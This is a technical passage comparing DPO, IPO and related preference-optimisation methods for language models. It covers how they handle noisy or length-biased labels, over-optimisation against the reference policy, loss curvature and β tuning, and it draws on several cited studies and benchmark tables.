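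*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared random and length-dependent label errors by training Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With the original labels, the model ranked 63.3% of test pairs correctly. Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered this to 62.3%, but flipping 10% in a way that favoured shorter responses lowered it to 51.7%. Dr. DPO, a variant designed to withstand noisy labels, fell from 66.2% to 44.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing, with 40% length-dependent flips.

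In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) included IPO in a similar test. They trained Llama 2 7B for three epochs on UltraFeedback data in which 30% or 50% of the pairs were biased towards longer responses. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with those of the supervised fine-tuned model.

| Method | Win rate, 30% biased | Win rate, 50% biased | Average tokens, 30% biased | Average tokens, 50% biased |
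|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2% | 35.5% | 407 | 418 |
| IPO | 45.2% | 43.3% | 372 | 426 |
| Conservative DPO | 33.5% | 29.4% | 366 | 361 |
| rDPO | 57.0% | 58.3% | 450 | 472 |

IPO beat DPO by about eight or nine points, but this is weak evidence that IPO resists the bias. The comparison has no run without added bias, so IPO might have been ahead anyway. With 150 test prompts, each win rate also has a standard error of about four points. IPO's responses grew by 53 tokens as the bias increased, compared with 11 for DPO. rDPO's high win rate is also hard to interpret, since its responses were the longest and GPT-4 may favour longer responses.

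In a second test, the same study flipped labels so that harmful responses appeared to be preferred. IPO's responses were slightly less harmful than DPO's at all three noise levels. At 5% noise, IPO had a harmfulness score of 3.34 and DPO 3.51. At 15%, IPO scored 3.57 and DPO 3.67.

Corrections that assume every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled give uneven results when the errors depend on the content. Xu and colleagues made label flips depend on features of each pair, such as response length, and trained Pythia 1B for one epoch. On HH_Golden, where the chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart, flipping 10% of the labels cut DPO's judged win rate from 87% to 34%, although it still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly. At that flip rate, rDPO scored 83% and conservative DPO 57%. On UltraFeedback, conservative DPO did better, scoring 68% to rDPO's 57%.

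Their own method estimates a separate flip probability for each pair and scored 89% on HH_Golden at the same flip rate. It had an advantage in this test because it estimated flips from response length, one of the features used to create the flips.

Labels from AI models contain systematic errors of their own. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained larger models on either human labels or labels from a much smaller model. The table shows how often a reward model scored the larger model's response higher after this training than before it, averaged over three datasets.

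| Trained model | DPO, human labels | DPO, small model's labels | IPO, human labels | IPO, small model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 58.4% | 57.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.7% | 74.8% | 74.6% | 73.7% |

Neither method clearly copes better with the small model's labels, and each result comes from a single run. On Anthropic's data, those labels matched the human ones only about 52% of the time. If the other 48% had been flipped at random, there would have been almost nothing to learn, so the small model's disagreements with people must have followed some pattern that the larger models could use. The scores may understate the harm, because the starting models had been trained to imitate the responses that each set of labels marked as chosen.

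## Does IPO overfit less than DPO in language-model training?

IPO is harder to overtrain than DPO, but it does not produce better models when both methods are well tuned. In two studies that tracked both methods during training on human comparisons of summaries, IPO stayed closer to the reference policy and lost less quality. Studies that tuned β separately for each method found almost no difference between IPO and DPO.

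### Three losses at seven values of β

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Each run made one pass through about 92,000 preference pairs, using DPO, IPO or SLiC with one of seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

All three losses led to over-optimisation, and judged win rates followed the same kind of curve as in RLHF. Most runs with a small β did best after training on only a quarter of the data. Their win rates then dropped while the KL divergence kept growing.

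At a given β, IPO generally ended up closer to the reference model than DPO and seemed less prone to over-optimisation. IPO showed little or no decline in performance with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The smallest model, however, moved far from the reference, and its performance began to decline almost immediately under every loss, including IPO.

Part of IPO's advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same β. *Generalized Preference Optimization* shows that, close to the reference policy, these smooth losses behave like a squared loss with a rescaled β. The scaling factor is the loss's curvature divided by the size of its slope, both measured at βh = 0. For DPO, this is 1/4 divided by 1/2, or one half. For IPO's loss as Rafailov and colleagues write it, (βh − 1)², the curvature and the size of the slope are both 2, so the factor is one.

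A DPO run with β = 0.1 therefore starts out like an IPO run with β = 0.05. At the same β, DPO should drift further from the reference model, even if both methods lose quality at the same distance from it. IPO's win rate at 6.9 billion parameters may have stayed steady because its runs never drifted far enough for quality to fall. A small decline would also be hard to detect, since a win rate measured on 256 prompts has a standard error of about three percentage points.

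### Quality fell before training repeated any pair

Many runs peaked after about 23,000 of the 92,000 pairs, when each new pair was still unfamiliar to the model. Repeated fitting of individual labels is the most plausible way for unbounded fitting to arise in real data, but it cannot explain the start of this decline.

Rafailov and colleagues blame poor coverage instead, which IPO's finite target does not cure, as their small tree experiment illustrated.

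They also suggest a token-by-token mechanism. If each token is a separate decision, the value of an unfinished response depends on all its possible continuations, including tokens that never appeared in the data. Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to two continuations with scores of 1 and 0. The value of the unfinished response is then 0.51 with β = 10, 0.62 with β = 1 and 0.93 with β = 0.1. As β shrinks, this value approaches the score of the best continuation, so one overrated token can skew what the model learns. This explanation also applies to any direct method, whatever the shape of its loss.

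Training statistics were poor predictors of the decline. Ranking accuracy was only weakly related to judged win rate for SLiC, as it was for DPO, and training loss was no more informative. For IPO, accuracy and win rate were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. Win rates improved at first as the probability of the chosen responses fell, and got worse only when it fell further.

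### Twenty thousand steps with a T5 model

Agarwal and colleagues trained for much longer. They started from a T5 model of 770 million parameters, already trained to imitate preferred summaries of Reddit posts. They trained it with DPO's logistic loss or IPO's squared loss for 20,000 steps of 32 pairs each. That is 640,000 pairs, or about seven passes through a dataset the size of the one Rafailov and colleagues used. They used Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model, to compare the resulting summaries with those of the starting model.

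Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first, and quality peaked at about 2,000 steps with each. It then collapsed with the logistic loss but stayed fairly stable to the end with the squared loss.

| | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| β in the plotted run | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average log-ratio gap at the end of training | 73.2 | 4.7 |
| Curvature of the loss at that gap | 0.00066 | 2.0 |
| Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses | Fell sharply | Fell mildly |

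A gap of 73.2 multiplies the odds of the chosen over the rejected response by about 6 × 10^31, while a gap of 4.7 multiplies them by about 110.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained versions of both losses that ignore the reference policy and compare the two responses' log-probabilities directly. Again, the logistic version collapsed and the squared version stayed stable. The difference in stability here therefore came from the shape of the loss, as Azar and colleagues' argument about DPO's missing target predicts.

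The plotted runs use different values of β, though. Agarwal and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for each loss. DPO did best with 0.1, while IPO's results hardly depended on β. The paper does not plot DPO at 0.5 or 1. At those values, DPO might have reached a lower peak but stayed there longer.

The average gap reported for IPO is also hard to reconcile with β = 0.5. The paper's squared loss is (βh − 1)², where h is the gap, so the target gap at that β is 2. An average gap of 4.7 would mean a loss of at least 1.8, which is higher than the untrained policy's loss of 1. The figure probably comes from a run with a smaller β. With β = 0.1 the target is 10, and disagreement between labellers could easily keep the average gap at about half of that. If so, the two gaps in the table do compare the methods at the same β.

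Other details of the set-up may have made DPO's collapse more severe. The learning rate rose gradually until step 2,000, so quality began to fall just as the rate reached its maximum. The instructions to Gemini called for very short summaries, and Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO made responses increasingly long. However, both methods had a small extra KL penalty, with a weight of 0.005, and DPO still collapsed.

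### The curvature theorem

Agarwal and colleagues explain the collapse with a theorem about the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes. If a loss is almost flat, a policy can have nearly the lowest possible loss and still be far from the best policy.

IPO's squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere, measured with respect to βh. DPO's curvature is σ(βh) × (1 − σ(βh)), which shrinks quickly as the gap grows:

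| βh | DPO's curvature | IPO's curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 2 |
| 7.32 | 0.00066 | 2 |

The last row corresponds to DPO's final gap of 73.2 with β = 0.1.

The proof has three steps:

- Suppose the trained policy's average loss is within ε of the lowest possible, and the curvature is at least c. The mean squared error in βh on the compared pairs is then at most 2ε/c.
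- If the compared responses cover the best policy's responses well enough, the error on those responses is at most a constant times larger.
- This error limits the KL divergence between the best policy and the trained one. The smaller c is, the looser the limit.

If ε = 0.001, the typical error in βh is at most about 0.03 with IPO's curvature. With DPO's final curvature, it could be as large as 1.7, which is more than the Bradley-Terry score difference for an 80% preference.

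The theorem does not prove that IPO gives better models, because it only sets an upper limit on the error, and DPO's actual error may be far below that limit. It also measures each method against its own best policy, which comes from a logistic curve for DPO and from the straight line described earlier for IPO. The theorem's main version assumes that the model can match the relevant curve or line exactly on every pair. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the straight line is the less realistic assumption, but argue that their experiment still favours the squared loss.

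DPO's tiny curvature also results partly from the collapse. The theorem concerns curvature around the best policy, whereas the published figures describe the policy at the end of training. If 80% of people prefer one response, DPO's best βh is 1.39, where its curvature is 0.16, about 12 times lower than IPO's. The 3,000-fold difference appears only once the gap has grown far beyond that point.

### The same task with β tuned separately

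*Generalized Preference Optimization*, from Google DeepMind, reports a similar experiment with a different result. The researchers trained T5 models on summaries with DPO, IPO, SLiC and three other losses. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled the pairs and judged the results, so its preferences served as the ground truth. The researchers trained models with each loss at a range of β values and tested them every 2,000 steps.

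| | Agarwal and colleagues | *Generalized Preference Optimization* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | People | A preference model |
| Length of training | 20,000 steps | 20,000 steps |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00001 and 0.00003 |
| Values of β | 0.1, 0.5 and 1 | A wide range, including 0.01 and 100 |
| Result | DPO collapses and IPO stays stable | Both rise and fall along similar curves |

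When *Generalized Preference Optimization* plotted win rate against KL divergence, every loss showed over-optimisation. The curves peaked at similar win rates and at about the same distance from the reference model. IPO did best with β near 1, while DPO and most other losses did best with β near 10, so DPO could match IPO with a stronger penalty.

DPO needed a larger β than IPO, as the theory predicts, but the ratio was about ten in the experiment and only two in the calculation. The calculation is for policies near the reference, so it leaves out everything that happens once the policy has moved away, including the flattening of DPO's loss.

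DPO's KL divergence varied slightly more than that of the other losses. IPO also kept the KL divergence lower than DPO did at the same β when β was large, but the losses hardly differed when β was small.

The experiment also helps to explain why a bounded gap gives only partial protection. With a large β, the KL divergence and the average squared gap on the recorded pairs rose together. With a small β, the gap grew quickly and its relationship to the KL divergence became much weaker. Because IPO's loss controls the KL divergence only indirectly, through the gap, it is much less effective at limiting the divergence when β is small, which is when that limit is most needed.

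A further test used human-labelled summaries, and Google's PaLM 2 model judged 2,000 examples. All the losses did best with β between about 0.1 and 1, and their peak results were again similar.

The most obvious reason the two T5 studies disagree about DPO is the learning rate. Agarwal and colleagues used a rate about three to ten times as high as the other study's, and they tried no β above 1. Both choices let DPO's gap grow faster. The labels also differed, and no experiment has varied these factors separately.

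### Benchmarks for tuned models

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight direct methods on newer models. In the Llama experiments, they tried 18 combinations of β and learning rate each for DPO and IPO, then reported each method's best result. Preference training lasted one pass over the data. The last column shows the target, 1/(2β), calculated using the best β for IPO.

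| Model and test | DPO | IPO | Best β for DPO | Best β for IPO | IPO's target for h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | 91.2% | 91.4% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 11.4% | 11.2% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8% | 28.2% | 0.003 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 19.1% | 0.003 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 30.2% | 30.0% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 |
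| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 32.8% | 32.3% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 100 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures adjust for response length. The mathematics rows give average accuracy over six sets of problems with checkable answers, so they do not depend on an AI judge.

None of these differences is large. IPO's lead of 1.4 points with Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly bigger than its standard error, and DPO's half-point lead in mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter model is at most weak evidence of a real difference. With Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of the eight methods, 24.5%.

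Whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered more. DPO and IPO are pairwise methods, whose losses depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores. Pointwise methods raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones on both benchmarks. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods waste capacity on changing the average score of a prompt's responses, which doesn't affect their order.

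### With a small β, the two losses are almost the same

The best settings for IPO in these experiments give it a very large target. A target of 500 means multiplying the odds of the chosen response by a 218-digit number. When the gap h is far below the target, IPO pushes it up with nearly constant strength for every pair. DPO does the same when β is tiny, because βh stays close to zero.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap wider, as a percentage of its strength at the start of training. The left columns use the best β values for Llama 3.1 8B, and the right columns use a more conventional β of 0.1.

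| Gap h | DPO, β = 0.003 | IPO, β = 0.001 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 76% | 0% |
| 20 | 97% | 96% | 24% | −300% |
| 100 | 85% | 80% | under 0.1% | −1,900% |

A negative number means that the loss narrows the gap. At a gap of 20 with β = 0.1, DPO widens the gap and IPO narrows it, but with the tuned values the two losses are hard to tell apart even at a gap of 100.

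The first version of *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* showed more generally that the gradients of such losses point in the same direction as β approaches zero. The similar performance of the tuned Llama models is therefore unsurprising. The learning rate and the single pass through the data must have done much to limit how far those policies moved, since IPO's target was too distant to limit them.

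The mathematics experiment with Qwen2.5 7B is a better test of the squared loss because its target of 10 was reachable. IPO scored 30.0% and DPO 30.2%, so the finite target neither visibly helped nor hurt.

### Matching β, and adding or averaging log-probabilities

The best β for IPO was between a tenth and a half of the best β for DPO, roughly in line with the factor of a quarter derived earlier for closely matched responses. In a study that runs both methods at the same β, IPO may therefore look safer or less effective than DPO because it has changed the model less.

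Implementation differences can have an even larger effect. Some implementations of IPO sum the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, as the original formula does, and others average them.

Suppose both responses are 100 tokens long and β = 0.1. If the program adds the log-probabilities, IPO's target for h is 5. If it averages them, the target is 5 per token, or 500 for the whole response. Averaging with β = 0.1 is therefore the same as adding with β = 0.001, which is the value that worked best for IPO on general instructions. Reusing a β chosen for one version in the other would change the target a hundredfold.

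When the responses differ in length, averaging over tokens can change the sign of the gap as well as its scale. Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of a 200-token chosen response by 10 and that of a 100-token rejected response by 8. The summed gap is −2, so the policy has moved towards the rejected response. The per-token averages are −0.05 and −0.08, so the averaged gap is +0.03 and the policy appears to have moved towards the chosen response. The averaged loss might still work well, but the derivation from average win rates no longer applies to it.

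Gorbatovski and colleagues list both DPO and IPO as methods that do not normalise for length, and trained them that way. A difference in length normalisation therefore does not explain why the two methods had close results.

### The best score is not a measure of overfitting

Benchmark comparisons usually report only the best model each method produced, which hides most of the overfitting. If 17 of DPO's 18 runs had collapsed and one had done well, the published score would be the same as if all 18 had done well.

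IPO and DPO can thus score equally even if IPO is less sensitive to the choice of β and the length of training. That lower sensitivity would help little if a developer can test many settings and saved versions, but the T5 experiment, in which the DPO model collapsed, suggests it could help a great deal if the developer trains only once, for a long time and with an untested β.

The claim that IPO prevents overfitting often appears without this distinction. Afzali and colleagues, for example, write that IPO's regularisation prevents overfitting to specific preference patterns and encourages better generalisation. In their experiments on human and model-generated labels, described in the previous section, the final win rates of DPO and IPO were within about one percentage point of each other, too close to show whether IPO prevents overfitting.

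A fair test would plot quality against KL divergence for each method, throughout training and at many values of β. The experiments by Rafailov and colleagues and those in *Generalized Preference Optimization* came closest to this. They disagree about how much IPO helps, but both found that a model trained with either DPO or IPO can lose quality by moving too far from the reference model.

### No matched test of all three methods

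No study appears to have trained RLHF, DPO and IPO on the same preference pairs, tuned each one separately and tracked its quality throughout training. Comparisons usually leave out one of the three. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trained the same base models with PPO, DPO and four other methods, but not IPO:

| Average benchmark score | Before | PPO | DPO |
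|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-3B | 4.84 | 4.94 | 4.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.33 | 6.23 | 6.45 |

PPO scored higher on one model and DPO on the other, and in each case the lower-scoring method did worse than the untrained model. Even a complete set of such scores could not show whether a method's performance had peaked and then fallen or had never reached its peak.

The published curves for RLHF cannot be compared directly with those for DPO and IPO. Gao and colleagues measured RLHF with a reward model's score, while Rafailov and colleagues measured DPO and IPO with GPT-4's choices, and the two studies used different models and data. Gao and colleagues' warning against using KL divergence to compare different methods also applies here, since RLHF might peak at a different KL divergence from the reference model than DPO or IPO without being any more or less prone to over-optimisation.
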